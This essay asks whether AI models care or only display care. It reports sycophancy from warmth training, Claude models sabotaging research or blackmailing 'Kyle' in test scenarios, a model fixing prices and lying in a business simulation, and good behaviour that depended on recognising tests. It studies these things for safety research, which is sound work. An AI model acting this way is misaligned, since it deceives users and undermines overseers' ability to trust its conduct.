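Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be a friend who cares about the user or a people-pleaser who wants to be liked. Either would write a good letter of condolence, so approving a thousand such letters leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Now suppose the people-pleaser would take a user's side against her sister 80% of the time and the friend 40%. Each approved answer that takes the user's side doubles the odds in favour of the people-pleaser, and after five they are 32 to 1.

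Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is too simple, because post-training also teaches models some new things. But the calculation shows why even a large number of kind answers that raters approved may be very weak evidence of whether a model cares or is trying to please. The two motives can be distinguished only where they lead to different answers, and raters tend to get those cases wrong.

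When training examples fit more than one motive, the documents a model was trained on earlier can determine which motive it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about their intended values, after pre-training and before alignment training. Models trained on different documents could then learn different values from the same alignment training.

### Training five models to sound warm

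People who write warmly may also soften unwelcome truths. If so, training a model to sound warm should make it less accurate, even when every training example is accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*.

They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts. They trained the five models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each model with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

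The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse a false belief, such as a sad user's suggestion that the Earth is flat.

Any further training might have damaged the models, so the researchers trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold and warm rewrites may have differed in other ways, but warmth is the most likely cause of the errors. All the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Since the models retained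 their knowledge, the training seems to have changed how their answers balanced accuracy against getting on with the user.

Someone who cares about a sad friend will usually take more trouble over answering that friend's medical question. The warm models instead gave their worst answers to sad users. Training them to seem caring had therefore made their behaviour less caring, at least when users needed facts.

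The study used rewritten examples rather than ratings, and the models date from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Under the persona selection model, those would be good examples because a people-pleaser would be unlikely to write them.

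### What is behind the character?

Even if developers manage to select a character who cares, whether the whole system cares depends on what else is in it. Marks and colleagues describe opposing views. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the network has aims of its own and wears the assistant as a mask, which it might one day take off. On the "operating system" view, the network works out what its characters would do, much as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the characters rather than the network.

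If the operating system view is right, nothing in a language model except the assistant could want anything, so a model with a caring assistant is about as close to a caring system as a language model can get. On the shoggoth view, something else in the model plays the assistant and may not care itself, just as a sober actress can play a drunk, so the assistant's kindness is little evidence that the system cares.

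A middle view is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the mechanism might select a devoted friend for a lonely user. That character might care as much as any character can, even though the mechanism selected it only because its devotion keeps the user online. The system would then be pursuing attention even though none of its characters wanted it.

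Marks and colleagues report an experiment that is relevant to these views but doesn't settle them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the version with only pre-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore given the model preferences that affect what it writes even when it isn't writing as the assistant. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters it writes.

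How easily another character can take over may matter more to users. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged the research more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas Tom's concern for Mara wouldn't change if someone called him Alex. Other models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

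### Giving away money that buys nothing

In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play several games that economists use to measure generosity, including the dictator game, and compared the results with those of many thousands of people. Where the chatbots differed from the average person, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. They acted roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's winnings.

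This sounds like caring, but a chatbot can't spend the money, so it gives up nothing by sharing it. Its choices also depend on the character it plays. In 2023, John Horton had GPT-3 play similar games, telling it in some cases to care only about fairness and in others only about its own payoff, and its choices changed to match. Descriptions of these games are common in text, and so is the opinion that an equal split is fair.

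A more informative test would put kindness in conflict with something the model has learned to pursue, such as completing its task. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximise profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut costs. It may have treated the simulation as a game, and caring people also try to bankrupt their relatives at Monopoly. Even so, a warm manner in conversation evidently didn't guarantee concern for those it did business with.

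### Refusing to blackmail Kyle

The blackmail scenario is closer to the test we need, because the email assistant Alex must either threaten to reveal Kyle's affair or lose its chance to pursue its assigned goal. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used this test and two similar ones, in which the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They studied which kinds of training reduce such behaviour, and whether the improvement carries over to situations unlike the training.

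| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Claude's values | 19% |

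Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, although the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Training on advice was the most efficient, needing about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. The advice was also the least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Learning only a rule against blackmail would not explain the improvement from such training. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit.

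In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none concerned blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the compassion for animals that faded after training on helpful answers. But the reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it may have helped preserve the improvements.

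The results suggest that training can change a disposition that affects behavior beyond the training examples. It is less clear that the disposition is caring. One published sample of the trained model's reasoning mentions that the evidence could destroy Kyle's marriage, but most of the case against blackmail concerns integrity, legitimate oversight and the precedent blackmail would set. A principled person who disliked Kyle might reason the same way.

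The tests also cover only a few kinds of harm, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out others. Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey heads a team at the same company and has experience of more recent models. The careful training described in *Teaching Claude Why* may therefore have worked better than training usually does.

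### Telling caring from its display

Toi and Batson separated concern from self-interest by varying whether students would have to face Carol again. Researchers could test models in a similar way by finding situations where a system that cares would act differently from one that has learned to win approval.

| Situation | If the system cares | If it only displays caring |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a belief that is harming them | It disagrees, and accepts a lower rating | It agrees warmly |
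| A stranger who will never rate the answer is in danger | It raises the danger, even if this delays the task | It finishes the task |
| Nobody will know whether it helped | It helps as much as before | It helps less |
| A friend or doctor could help the user better | It sends the user to them | It keeps the user talking |
| Its first attempt to help has failed | It tries something else | It offers more sympathy |
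| The developers give it another name | It behaves the same | It may behave differently |

The evidence against existing models is strongest for the first row, given the results from Cheng's and Ibrahim's groups. That evidence isn't conclusive, because people who care about their friends flatter them too. The second row resembles the story of Mary and the mouldy crisps, except that the model would get a chance to warn her. It also tests whether a model notices a need without being prompted, which people with psychopathic traits often fail to do.

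The third row is hard to test because a model's behaviour may depend on whether it detects a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signal for recognising tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour in one evaluation rose from 0% to 8%. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test, much as people may give more when they know others are watching.

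Developers could also train a model on every row of the table, and a good score would then show only that the training had worked. New situations would be more informative, especially ones in which the usual signs of kindness are unhelpful. For example, a user who is trying to spend less time talking to the assistant might need it to be brief and dull.
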